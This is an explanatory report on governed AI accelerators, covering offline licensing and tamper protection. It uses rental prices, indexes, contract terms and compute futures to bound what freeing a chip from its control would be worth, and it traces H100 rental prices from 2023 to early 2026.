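# Rental prices of AI accelerators as a measure of what tampering with a governed chip unlocks

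## Governed AI chips and the question of what an attacker gains

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of neural networks far faster than an ordinary processor can. Companies install thousands of them in data centres and either use them or rent them out by the hour. Some researchers and legislators want future accelerators to be governed chips, with a built-in control that would limit, license or report what the chip does. A freed chip is one that still computes after someone has defeated its control. How strong the control needs to be depends largely on what a freed chip is worth. The most convenient estimate is the price of renting the same kind of chip on the open market, which fell from 2023 to late 2025 and rose through 2026.

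Most accelerators in use are graphics processing units (GPUs) that the American company Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). AMD, Google, Amazon, Intel and Huawei have competing designs. The usual example in the literature is Nvidia's H100, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) prices at $30,000. Developers train large models on many accelerators at once. Meta used 16,000 H100s for 54 days to train its Llama 3 model, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version with slower links between chips, for 56 days to train its V3. The natural unit for such jobs is the accelerator-hour, the use of one accelerator for one hour. Meta's run took about 20.7 million accelerator-hours and DeepSeek's about 2.75 million.

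Large companies own most of these chips. The biggest owners are the hyperscalers, general cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, followed by neoclouds such as CoreWeave, whose main business is renting out AI chips. Their customers range from university groups to AI developers that have outgrown their own data centres. Renting gives customers computing time but not the physical access to the chip that an owner or a thief has. Governments have an interest in whether customers rent or own. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends limiting direct sales to small buyers and steering them towards cloud access, because a few large data centres are easier to track than many small ones.

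The case for building controls into AI chips starts with the fact that hardware is harder to copy than data or algorithms, which spread around the world at almost no cost. Accelerators are physical objects that come from a handful of suppliers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules aimed at them would leave nearly everyone else unaffected. The United States already restricts their export to China, but export rules apply at the border, and smugglers get chips across it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that export controls have to be very broad to work at all, which hurts American firms and alienates partner countries. A control built into the chip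 could be narrower, and it could also let states check each other's compliance with a future agreement on AI.

Legislators have so far proposed milder controls than a licence. Eight members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make chipmakers build location verification into exported chips, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). One of its backers, Representative Bill Foster, had planned a bill that might also have kept a diverted chip from booting, PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs* reported. The draft that CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes avoids mandatory kill switches and defers any throttling of performance until after a feasibility study. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's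 Doubts* (2026) reports Foster's later account that Nvidia's representatives privately called the tracking feasible, although the industry's association had publicly doubted it. On 3 December 2026 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a group of chip bills that committee members want in the annual defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

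### Offline licensing

Offline licensing, under which a chip computes only while it holds an unspent permit, is the control that best fits a market price. Onni Aarne, Gabriel Kulp and their colleagues outlined the idea, and Petrie (2024) later worked out a minimal version in detail in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*.

A licence in this design is a small file containing the identity of one chip, a serial number, and the number of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock) the chip may run. The regulator signs the file with a secret cryptographic key. The chip holds the matching public key, which can be used to check a signature but not to forge one. At start-up the chip checks its memory for a licence that names it, has a genuine signature, and has a higher serial number than any licence it has used before, so that no licence works twice. If it finds one, it records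 the licence as used and adds the allowance to a meter. The meter counts down as the chip works, and at zero the chip stops computing until its owner supplies a new licence.

The scheme is called "offline" because none of this needs an internet connection. An owner can e-mail the regulator a list of chip identity numbers and load the licences it sends back. The regulator's power comes from being able to refuse further licences. If an inspection finds chips missing, the regulator stops issuing licences for them, and whoever has them soon can't use them.

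Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 GHz would use up in about 163 hours, just under a week. Petrie chose clock cycles because they track the time a chip spends in use more closely than any other measure. Such a licence is therefore in effect a permit for a number of accelerator-hours, which is also what cloud companies sell.

The 2024 design was a stopgap that would have reached chips already on the market through an update to their firmware, the low-level code that runs a device. Petrie thought this possible within a year, but it would have given weak protection against anyone with physical access to the chip. Later proposals put the control into the hardware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, would seal each accelerator in an enclosure with a second processor, which could require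 a valid licence for some computations but not others. A few months later Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed scattering thousands of tiny licence-checking circuits across the chip. Each would start with an allowance of zero whenever the chip powers on, and would block an operation the chip needs until it was licensed. Ten thousand of them would take up less than one percent of an H100. The proposed uses of licensing have also widened. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats it as a "pause button" that governments could use to halt AI development after the chips are in place.

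No one has yet built licensing for AI accelerators that is as secure as its proponents want. Intel already sells licences that unlock functions on some of its processors, but those schemes do not have to withstand a rich attacker who owns the hardware. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated the feasibility of 20 mechanisms and placed on-chip metering, on which licensing depends, among those that still need research and have no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more pessimistic and predicts that on-chip mechanisms will have irreparable flaws without a major effort, which might extend to replacing millions of chips. The dispute is partly about engineering and partly about how much engineering is enough, which depends on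 who would bother to attack.

### Tampering, and when it pays

Tampering is physical or digital interference with a chip to alter, disable or bypass its control. Tamper evidence lets an inspector detect interference quickly and cheaply. Tamper response is an automatic reaction to interference, such as erasing the chip's secret keys or permanently disabling the chip.

Tamper evidence and tamper response deter in different ways. Tamper evidence depends on someone inspecting the chip and on a penalty if they find tampering. It suits a company with a reputation and a known address, but does little against a smuggler whose chips no inspector will see. Tamper response needs no inspector. A chip that destroys itself provides no hours of computing, so the attacker loses a chip with each failed attempt. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying what an owner has done, but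 also want tamper response where the control has to bind an owner who may later defy it openly. Ansari argues for tamper evidence as the general standard, on the model of nuclear inspections.

Hardly anyone in this literature demands a perfect control. Under the heading "How Secure is Secure Enough?", Petrie and Aarne set the bar at the point where "the cost of circumvention outweighs the benefits for most actors". Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, builds a more general model on the same footing, in which actors weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it, and the number who find it worthwhile grows as that cost falls. For an attack aimed at profit the rule is simple: it is deterred when it costs more than it brings in. (A government that wants the computing for a weapons programme, and does not mind who knows, is following some other rule.)

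The cost side has several parts. An attacker pays once to find a method that works, then pays again for the labour on each chip and for the chips that don't survive, and runs some risk of punishment throughout. Because the first of these is a single outlay, scale matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a method costs $50 million to develop and $2,000 to apply to each chip:

| Chips freed | Cost per chip |
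|---|---|
| 1,000 | $52,000 |
| 10,000 | $7,000 |
| 100,000 | $2,500 |

If a freed chip is worth $5,000, only the largest of these operations makes money. At $20,000 the middle one does too, and at $60,000 all three do. The control is the same in every case, so an engineer who knows exactly what an attack costs still can't tell whether the control is strong enough without knowing what a freed chip is worth.

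Published designs cover the cost of tampering in much more detail than the payoff. The main adversary in Petrie's proposal for embedded off-switches is a secret project with $1 billion that wants to unlock 10,000 chips or more. That budget allows at most $100,000 per chip, more than three times the price of an H100. Planning around what the attacker could spend is sensible if the attacker is after something other than money. An attacker who is after money would not spend $100,000 to unlock a $30,000 chip unless a working chip had become worth far more than its purchase price.

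Overestimating what an attacker gains is also costly, because protection adds to the price of every chip, including those whose owners would never tamper. Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would feel a significant burden at an extra 1 to 2 percent in typical circumstances, at 5 percent if regulation required the control, and at 20 percent if it had high-level backing. On a $30,000 chip, those thresholds range from $300 to $6,000. Whether $6,000 of protection is justified depends on what it keeps an attacker from gaining.

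### The replacement argument

The quantity to estimate is a chip's unlocked value, which is how much more the chip is worth to its holder when freed than when its control is working. Estimating this directly looks infeasible because it seems to require knowing the attacker's plans. One way around this is the replacement argument, which is that nobody would pay more to free a chip than it costs to rent the same computing. The argument rests on three premises.

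1. The attacker could rent the same number of accelerator-hours, on the same kind of chip, at the market price.
2. To the attacker, an hour on a freed chip is as good as a rented hour.
3. With its control working, the chip would yield the attacker nothing.

The payoff from freeing a chip is therefore at most the number of hours it will run multiplied by the market price per hour, before the adjustments that a usable formula needs.

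If a user can rent the compute it needs, tampering with governed chips saves it only the rent, however profitable its plans are. Suppose a company expects to earn $1 billion from a model as demanding to train as DeepSeek's V3, which took 2.75 million accelerator-hours. That is more than $360 per hour, but if the company can rent those hours at, say, $2 each, freed chips save it only $5.5 million. The first two premises therefore let us calculate the gain without knowing the project's value or what the attacker plans to do. The third premise sets the starting point. If the governed chip yields nothing, every hour it runs after tampering counts in full as a gain.

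All three premises are plausible. A stolen chip under Petrie's licensing scheme fits the third almost exactly, because it does no work once its last licence expires. In support of the first, even buyers whom the United States bars from importing advanced chips have often been able to rent them, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access through the cloud "a path of least resistance" for them. But each premise can fail, and the ceiling holds only if all three are true.

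## What a price per accelerator-hour measures

The replacement argument depends on a market price, but one chip model can have dozens of prices on the same day. According to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026), functionally identical H100s rented in July 2026 for as little as $1.38 an hour on small marketplaces and as much as $12.29 from hyperscalers. Anyone who caps the gain from a freed chip at "the rental price" can therefore be off by a factor of nearly nine, even before they consider the attacker.

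### Commitment, seller and service

An on-demand price is the hourly rate for a rental that the customer can continue or end at will. In cloud price lists, a spot price is the rate for capacity that the provider may take back at short notice. Some indexes use "spot" more loosely for the price of immediate use, so its meaning needs checking in each source. A term contract covers a fixed period, commonly one to five years.

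Capacity that the provider can take back is usually left over and therefore cheap, but its price floats, and in a shortage it can cost more than anything else on the list. In early 2026 customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for interruptible use of a B200, the chip with which Nvidia followed the H100 generation, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). (SemiAnalysis is a research firm that tracks chips and data centres. It also helps AI developers find capacity to rent.)

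A provider of on-demand accelerators sets a price and keeps it until it has too many idle chips or none, so its posted price stays flat for a long time and then jumps. SemiAnalysis considers the share of chips in use a better day-to-day indicator of demand than the price. The posted price is least informative in a shortage, because a provider with no chips left can keep posting a price at which no new customer can rent. On-demand H100s cost $2.20 to $3.00 an hour in January 2026 and were sold out from February.

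Prices also vary by seller. Google's list price for a server with eight H100s was $88.49 an hour in July 2026, or about $11.06 per chip, several times what most neoclouds charge. Customers often pay less than the list price. In mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds was $2.74, while the median of 36 advertised on-demand prices was $3.53, or 29 percent more. Discounts probably don't explain the whole gap, since the two measures cover different providers and slightly different days.

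Most rental volume has no posted price because it trades on privately negotiated contracts of six months or longer. Large neoclouds want contracts of at least a year and prefer two, three or five. One reason is that a neocloud with a five-year contract can borrow over the same five years with little exposure to changes in rental prices. Another is that a few large deals take less sales work than dozens of small ones. AI developers get a very large block of computing at once and a say in how the data centre is built. These deals start at around 50 megawatts, enough for about 24,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the contract with the neocloud and resells the computing to an AI developer, because lenders trust the hyperscaler's credit more.

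SemiAnalysis has an interest in stressing private contracts, since it sells data on them and arranges some. But the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, takes the same preliminary view in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) that undisclosed bilateral agreements account for most of the economic value. So the prices that are easiest to look up cover the smaller part of the market.

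Any rental price covers much more than a chip. The chip sits in a server with ordinary processors and memory, in a building with power and cooling, on a network fast enough for thousands of chips to work on one job. Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) rated cloud providers for SemiAnalysis in *ClusterMAX 3.0*, testing storage, monitoring, support, security and orchestration (the software that assigns jobs to machines) as well as computing. The hourly price also has to cover the provider's financing costs and the hours when nobody rents the chip. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) point out in *The Second Contract* that operators rarely move a rack once it is installed, so the market reprices an hour of use rather than the chip itself when a contract ends.

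A provider won't accept less for an accelerator-hour than it would get by leaving the rack switched off, and a customer won't pay more than it would spend to produce the hour itself. Where the price falls between those limits depends on how much each side needs the other. Microsoft accounted for 67 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and a customer of that size may get a price that nobody else can.

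What the rental price covers depends on the contract. AI developers that sign for four or five years often rent bare machines and run their own software on them, while on-demand customers usually get a service that is ready to use. Part of the gap between high on-demand prices and low contract prices therefore reflects the added service. A chip unlocked by tampering comes with neither that service nor a building to house it.

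### Four indexes and one chip

A rental index combines separate rental prices into one published number. In early December 2026, the prices on four indexes for an hour on a B200 ranged from about $6.62 to $8.92, a gap of 35 percent.

SemiAnalysis computes its composite every hour from prices at hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and aggregators. Each provider contributes at most one price per hour, and hyperscalers count for more than the rest, according to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. SemiAnalysis rejects implausible jumps, and when a price is missing it reuses the provider's last price for a while. It blends in a survey of contract prices for the H100 but has no survey for the B200, so the B200 figure relies on prices collected automatically.

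Silicon Data, a New York company, publishes daily indexes. It lists separate neocloud and hyperscaler indexes for the H100 but only one index for the B200. The B200 index stood at $6.94 on 21 November 2026, according to Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* page. The third index, from Ornn, tracks the spot market.

The newest prices are from Platts, the part of S&P Global best known for pricing oil and gas. It announced daily American prices for computing on 1 December 2026 (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*). Platts covers four chips (H100, H200, B200 and B300), prices on-demand and interruptible service separately, and quotes each in two units, which makes 16 prices a day. "The Platts price of a B200" could therefore mean the price of either service.

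Differences of method could easily produce the whole gap. If neoclouds charged $6.50 for a B200 and hyperscalers $11 (invented figures), an index that gave hyperscalers a tenth of the weight would come out at $6.95 and one that gave them half at $8.75, even if every price in both were correct. Judging by the October figures for the H100, the choice between advertised and completed rentals, along with the accompanying change of providers, seems to make a difference of nearly 30 percent by itself.

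SemiAnalysis's H100 composite was only $2.80 per hour in March 2026, even though its heavier weight for hyperscalers should raise it. A composite that low leaves almost no room for list prices of $11. SemiAnalysis prefers inputs that move with the market over static list prices, and that choice probably affects the composite more than the weights do.

Contract terms can matter as much. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the SemiAnalysis composite for the H100 fell from $2.84 to $2.80, while the midpoint of the firm's range for one-year H100 contracts rose almost 40 percent, from $1.70 to $2.35. Someone who followed only the composite would not have seen that the market was the tightest in two years.

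The indexes may also disagree because they react at different speeds. An index that rejects sudden jumps or carries old prices forward will trail one that doesn't when the market jumps, as it did in spring 2026. Ornn's B200 price rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April, according to Tunguz, a venture capitalist who writes about the AI market. That was 35 percent higher than SemiAnalysis's April figure of $3.68 for the same chip. The gap was about the same in December, so the newer disagreement doesn't look like an early flaw in one index.

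The H200, an H100 with more memory, would be a useful second test, but SemiAnalysis publishes no index for it, so it is impossible to compare all four. For the B200, it is sensible to use the whole range in any estimate of unlocked value. Even an error of 35 percent is small compared with the uncertainty about what an attack would cost.

### The price of commitment

In early December 2026, Silicon Data's rates for a B200 were $7.21 an hour at spot, $6.72 for a 12-month commitment and $5.99 for a 24-month commitment. The 24-month rate was 17 percent below the spot rate. If each rate is an average over its term, the two commitment rates imply a price of $5.26 an hour for the second year alone (2 × 5.99 − 6.72).

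Some of that discount compensates the customer for taking over the provider's risk that chips will sit idle or that a new model will make them unattractive. SemiAnalysis's contract prices also assume that the customer prepays about a quarter, which amounts to a loan to the provider. The rest of the discount may simply reflect an expectation that rents will fall.

Bigger discounts show up in the contracts of data-centre companies. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared what customers pay per megawatt of capacity per year. SemiAnalysis's figure of 24,000 GB300 chips to 50 megawatts, or 480 per megawatt, allows a rough conversion to accelerator-hours:

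| Commitment | Dollars per megawatt-year | Rough equivalent per accelerator-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months (CoreWeave) | about $40 million | $9.50 |
| 3 years (IREN, recent contracts) | over $20 million | over $4.75 |
| 5 years (IREN with Nvidia) | $18.2 to $18.7 million | $4.33 to $4.45 |
| 5 years (Nscale, average) | $13.45 million | $3.20 |
| 5 years (IREN with Microsoft) | $9.7 million | $2.31 |

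The last column is only a rough guide, because the contracts cover different chips and don't all count megawatts the same way. The companies also signed at different times, so some five-year deals may be cheap because rents were low that month. Even so, a customer that wanted computing for a few months paid at least twice as much per unit as one that signed for five years.

A longer commitment isn't always cheaper. When Silicon Data launched its forward curve in April 2026, some long contracts cost more than on-demand use because some companies were desperate enough for future capacity to pay extra to secure it (SiliconANGLE, 2026). With oil or wheat, traders limit such differences by buying the cheap goods now and storing them, but nobody can store an hour of computing. The price of next year's hours can therefore be much higher or lower than today's, and multiplying a spot price by a chip's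 remaining life can give a badly wrong estimate of what those hours are worth.

### Converting between chips

An hour on a B200 buys more computing than an hour on an H100. By Nvidia's specifications, the B200 does about 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations per second and has more than twice as much memory. On 21 November 2026, Silicon Data's indexes were $6.94 an hour for the B200 and $3.10 for the H100, a ratio of 2.2, so the two chips cost nearly the same per operation.

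That result doesn't always hold. The H200 is no faster at arithmetic than the H100, so the B200 should also cost more than twice as much as the H200. In early March 2026, Ornn's price for the B200 was only $0.28, or about 14 percent, above its price for the H200. By late April the difference was $1.80, or 57 percent. The chips were the same, but customers wanted to run different jobs. Tunguz links the jump to new AI models that need the B200's larger memory. SemiAnalysis observes that some very large models run best on Nvidia's newest systems, while H100s can still be the cheapest way to train.

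Several organisations have proposed a common unit of computation to get around this. In May 2026, CME Group, the American exchange company, and Silicon Data announced a "standardized compute unit" equal to an hour of 16-bit arithmetic on one H100, with preset coefficients for other chips. The Chinese company DataCanvas already bills customers in a unit of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second sustained for an hour, which is the peak rate of Nvidia's older A100.

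Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, object that such units measure the performance listed on a data sheet. Jobs get less than that because chips wait for each other, overheat, break down or share their time with other jobs. They found that ratings calibrated on real workloads and ratings projected from data sheets differed by 10.5 percent for the H200 and by 74.2 percent for AMD's MI300X. They are promoting their own unit, but the problem is real. For estimating unlocked value, it is safer to use the rental price of the chip in question and to convert only if no one rents that chip out.

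Pricing by the token starts from the other end. A token is the small piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes. Platts quotes its prices per million output tokens as well as per hour. The two units are connected by how fast a chip produces tokens:

price per million tokens = price per hour × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600)

A chip that rents for $7.20 an hour and generates 5,000 tokens a second (a hypothetical speed) produces 18 million tokens an hour, at $0.40 per million. If better software doubles the speed, the price per million falls to $0.20, but the rent stays the same. Token prices therefore add information about how much a chip produces in an hour, which is relevant to someone who would use freed chips to run a model for customers, but not to someone who would use them to train one.

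Silicon Data's token index measures the market for AI services and is a poor guide to the value of a chip. It averages what customers pay AI companies for a million tokens, weighted by use, and it fell from $0.79 to $0.65 in the week to 21 November 2026. Silicon Data notes that the index can move without any company changing a price, because customers switch to cheaper models.

### Futures and the regulator's doubts

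Compute futures would give the market a public price for computing months or years ahead, which it now lacks. In August 2026 CME Group announced two futures contracts on its New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX), one for the H100 and one for the B200. Under CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), each contract represents 730 accelerator-hours, or one chip running for an average month, and traders could buy contracts for months up to three years ahead. The contracts would settle in cash against Silicon Data's rental indexes, with no computing delivered. Dina (2026) explains in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* that a data-centre operator could sell futures to lock in its income, and an AI developer could buy them to cap its costs.

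Other exchanges have similar plans. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down* (2026) mentions a joint project of Ornn and the exchange company ICE. Li and colleagues describe a third plan, from Nodal Exchange and the index provider Compute Desk.

The CFTC published its request for comment on 19 August, eight days after CME's announcement, and took comments until 20 October, according to Baker Botts' *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives* (2026). The agency doubts that computing is yet the kind of good that can support a futures market. Buyers and sellers set prices in opaque private deals, prices differ widely between providers and regions, and an hour of computing from one provider is not a perfect substitute for an hour from another. A few dominant companies may also have the power to set prices.

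Exchanges may list only contracts that are not readily open to manipulation, and the CFTC asks how an index of computing prices could meet that test. It says a computing provider could move an index by changing its own posted price, steering capacity towards or away from a marketplace that feeds the index, or making or withholding trades while the index provider is taking its reading. This could be profitable, since a trader with 10,000 of CME's contracts gains or loses $730,000 for every ten-cent move in the index. The CFTC also asks whether it should allow a contract to settle on data it cannot check itself.

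Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* points out that a company using futures to protect itself is still exposed if the index doesn't follow the price of the capacity it actually rents. This can happen even when nobody manipulates the index. CME had planned to start trading on 5 October, but the review of its contracts now runs until 8 January 2027.

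Opacity is a more serious problem than manipulation for an estimate of what tampering is worth. If most computing is sold at prices that nobody publishes, every index is an inference from the minority of deals that are visible, and averaging over more months doesn't fix that. Manipulation is profitable because a futures contract settles on a particular day's price, but moving the price for a day or a week would hardly change an average over the years that a chip stays in use.

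### Matching the series to the use

An attacker who plans to use a freed chip for years avoids the cost of a long rental, so the right series is the price customers actually pay for the same chip on term contracts of similar length. For the H100, that could be SemiAnalysis's one-year contract series, which draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. For the B200, it could be Silicon Data's 24-month rate. Long contracts also tend to include the least service, which makes them the closest match to a bare chip.

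The secret project in Petrie's threat model seeks 10,000 chips or more, and on-demand prices are irrelevant to a buyer of that size. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis had trouble finding even 64 H100s or H200s to rent. The choice of price series also makes a large difference to the estimated cost. Over two years of continuous use, a B200 costs about $105,000 at $5.99 an hour and $156,000 at $8.92, before accounting for idle time or running costs.

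For someone who would resell the hours at once, the relevant price is a short-term one, preferably from completed rentals. Hyperscalers' prices are too high for this purpose because they include support and a reputation that a seller of freed chips can't offer. Customers would have reason to expect such a seller to disappear without notice, so an interruptible price, such as the one Platts now publishes, is a better estimate than an on-demand one. The bottom of the marketplace range may be better still. It was $1.38 an hour in July 2026, half of what completed neocloud rentals of the H100 fetched in October.

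The price should also come from where the chip is. Platts covers the United States, and a diverted chip is more likely to be somewhere else. *Launch of SMM GPU Cloud Compute Spot Price Index* (2026), from the Chinese price-reporting company Shanghai Metals Market, describes a daily index for China that began in July 2026 and combines completed deals with public listings. In September the company added a series for Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, described in its *Launch of "SMM Southeast Asia Compute Rental Retail Price"* (2026). This series separates on-demand, interruptible, one-year and three-year prices but uses only public retail prices, so a reseller should expect to earn less than it shows. Posted prices are especially likely to overstate a seller's earnings when the market is falling. In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling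 Rental Rates* described such a market. A reseller would then have had to compete with legitimate providers trying to fill idle machines.

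## How H100 and newer chip rental prices moved from 2023 to December 2026

The price of renting an H100 fell for about two and a half years and reached its low in the second half of 2025. It then rose quickly, and by April 2026 a one-year contract cost more than at any time since early 2024. Newer chips also became more expensive to rent during 2026. Prices for some of them slipped in November, and analysts disagree about what that means.

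The table shows H100 rental prices over time in dollars per accelerator-hour. The composite, on-demand and contract prices come from SemiAnalysis. Its ranges cover the middle half of surveyed prices, and each midpoint is the average of the range's two ends. The last column is a separate index from Silicon Data, and its 2025 figure is calculated from the index's 57 percent rise over the following year. The columns measure different things, so rates of change are meaningful only within one column.

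| Period | Composite | On-demand | One-year contract | Contract midpoint | Silicon Data index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st half 2023 | — | — | 2.70–3.40 | 3.05 | — |
| 2nd half 2023 | 6.62 | — | 2.65–3.30 | 2.98 | — |
| 1st quarter 2024 | 5.78 | — | 2.50–3.10 | 2.80 | — |
| 2nd quarter 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 | 2.35 | — |
| 3rd quarter 2024 | 4.44 | 3.45 | 2.15–2.45 | 2.30 | — |
| 4th quarter 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 | 2.00 | — |
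| 1st quarter 2025 | 3.60 | 2.70–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 | 1.95 | — |
| 2nd quarter 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 | 1.95 | — |
| July 2025 | 2.79 | 2.25–3.00 | 1.70–2.00 | 1.85 | — |
| September 2025 | 2.90 | 2.00–3.00 | 1.50–2.00 | 1.75 | — |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 | 1.70 | — |
| November 2025 | 2.80 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–2.00 | 1.73 | about 1.96 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 | 1.78 | — |
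| February 2026 | 2.83 | sold out | 1.80–2.35 | 2.08 | — |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | sold out | 2.00–2.70 | 2.35 | — |
| April 2026 | — | sold out | 2.10–2.70 | 2.40 | — |
| Late November 2026 | — | — | — | — | 3.08 |

### How fast prices fell

SemiAnalysis's composite fell 58 percent between the second half of 2023 and July 2025. The midpoint of its one-year contract range fell 44 percent between the first half of 2023 and October 2025. If each period is dated to its middle, the first fall took 1.79 years and the second 2.54 years, which gives these yearly rates:

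- composite: (2.79 ÷ 6.62)<sup>1/1.79</sup> ≈ 0.62, a fall of 38 percent a year
- one-year contracts: (1.70 ÷ 3.05)<sup>1/2.54</sup> ≈ 0.79, a fall of 21 percent a year

The different dates explain very little of this. The contract midpoint fell by 23 percent a year over the period the composite covers.

Most of the difference comes from where the two series started. The composite was 2.2 times the contract price in late 2023 but only 1.5 times by July 2025. Over that period, the composite fell by $3.83 and the contract midpoint by about $1.13. The other $2.70, or 70 percent of the composite's fall, came from a shrinking premium over the contract price. Some premium is normal in a falling market, because a one-year contract covers months in which computing will be cheaper. But a customer who correctly expected prices to fall 38 percent a year would have wanted only about 21 percent off the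 current price for a one-year deal, and contracts in late 2023 were 55 percent below the composite. The rest of the gap probably reflects the composite's extra weight on hyperscalers, which charge more, and what customers would pay to get chips at once.

The slower rate of decline, 21 percent a year for contract prices, is the relevant one for an attacker who would otherwise sign a long rental. But even that rate predicted later prices poorly. If contract prices had kept falling at that rate after October 2025, the midpoint in April 2026 would have been about $1.51. It was $2.40, or 58 percent higher. The average fall from early 2023 to April 2026 was about 8 percent a year, but that average combines a long fall with a sharp rise.

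H100s originally rented for about $4.70 an hour, according to *$2 H100s*, an October 2024 article by Cheah, a founder of Featherless.AI, which runs open AI models for customers. The article gives the 2023 price as $8 "if you could get them", and says the price went above that because start-ups were desperate to train a model before their next round of fundraising. Accounts of the H100's fall often start at $8, which makes the drop look much steeper than it does from the original rate. The $2 figure came from resale markets, and by August 2024 customers willing to bid for a small block of H100s for a few days or weeks could pay $1 to $2.

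The drop from $8 to $2 was 75 percent in about a year, but it compares what buyers paid in a panic with the price of leftover capacity. SemiAnalysis's contract midpoint fell by about 28 percent between the second half of 2023 and the second half of 2024. Cheah estimated that prices were falling by at least 40 percent a year, especially for small clusters, which is close to the composite's rate.

The two sources are hard to reconcile on 2023 prices. Cheah recalls providers pushing customers into commitments of three to five years at more than $4 an hour, typically with half or all of the money due up front. SemiAnalysis's range for one-year contracts topped out at $3.40 at the time, and longer commitments usually cost less per hour. That range covers only the middle half of the survey, so it may exclude start-ups that paid extra to get chips sooner. Still, the 2023 price level is less certain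 than the direction prices moved afterwards.

### Why rents fell until late 2025

Much of the supply that brought prices down came from customers who had ordered it in the panic. In 2023, H100 shipments ran six months or more behind schedule. Cheah describes them arriving in 2024, when many of the start-ups that had reserved them no longer needed them. Those start-ups had already paid for much of the capacity, so they were better off renting it out at a low price than leaving it idle. They offered it through resellers and auctions, often for less than the main providers charged.

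Meanwhile, small customers' demand for training had shrunk. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had become good enough that most companies preferred to adapt one rather than train their own. Adapting a model typically took four servers or fewer, while training even a fairly small model from scratch took at least 16. Cheah estimated that fewer than 50 teams worldwide were looking for 16 or more H100 servers to train a model, while more than 50 clusters of that size existed. The largest developers were leaving the rental market to build their own data centres. Cheaper chips from AMD, Intel and Nvidia itself were often adequate for customers who only wanted to run models.

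These are one participant's estimates, and Featherless.AI benefits when H100s are cheap, but the account matches what SemiAnalysis reports from the sellers' side. Before late 2025, neoclouds had plenty of unrented chips and competed on price to rent them out. They also had good reason to accept low prices right away, because nearly everyone expected rents for Nvidia's Hopper chips, the H100 and H200, to drop once its newer Blackwell chips arrived in volume. Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, do the same work at a much lower cost.

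In June 2025, Amazon cut on-demand prices by up to 45 percent for its H100 servers, up to 26 percent for a newer Hopper model and up to 33 percent for servers with the older A100, according to AWS's *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025). In the same notice, Amazon added discounts for customers who commit to its B200 servers. AWS (2025) attributed the cuts to economies of scale. Competition probably mattered at least as much, since the going on-demand rate in SemiAnalysis's survey had already fallen to between $2.50 and $3.00.

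The cut shows why the series need to be kept separate. Between the second quarter of 2025 and July, the composite fell by 16 percent, while the contract midpoint fell by only 5 percent. Amazon's cut probably explains much of that difference, because the composite gives extra weight to hyperscalers. It would have had little effect on a company already renting H100s from a neocloud on a one-year contract.

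By October 2025 the contract midpoint had fallen to $1.70. A year earlier, Cheah had calculated that buying and installing a new H100 for $50,000 would lose money over five years if rents started below $1.65, even if the chip was rented out every hour. The calculation assumed that the rent would fall gradually to half its starting level. Rents for existing chips could still drop below that threshold, because their owners do better to rent them out at any price above the running cost. But with rents so close to it, companies had little reason to buy more H100s, so there was less spare capacity when demand returned.

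### The sold-out market of early 2026

Rents stopped falling while most people in the market still expected Blackwell to push them lower. The bottom of SemiAnalysis's on-demand range rose from $2.00 to $2.20 in October 2025, the month contract prices reached their low. The contract midpoint then rose slightly for three months before jumping about 17 percent in February and 13 percent in March.

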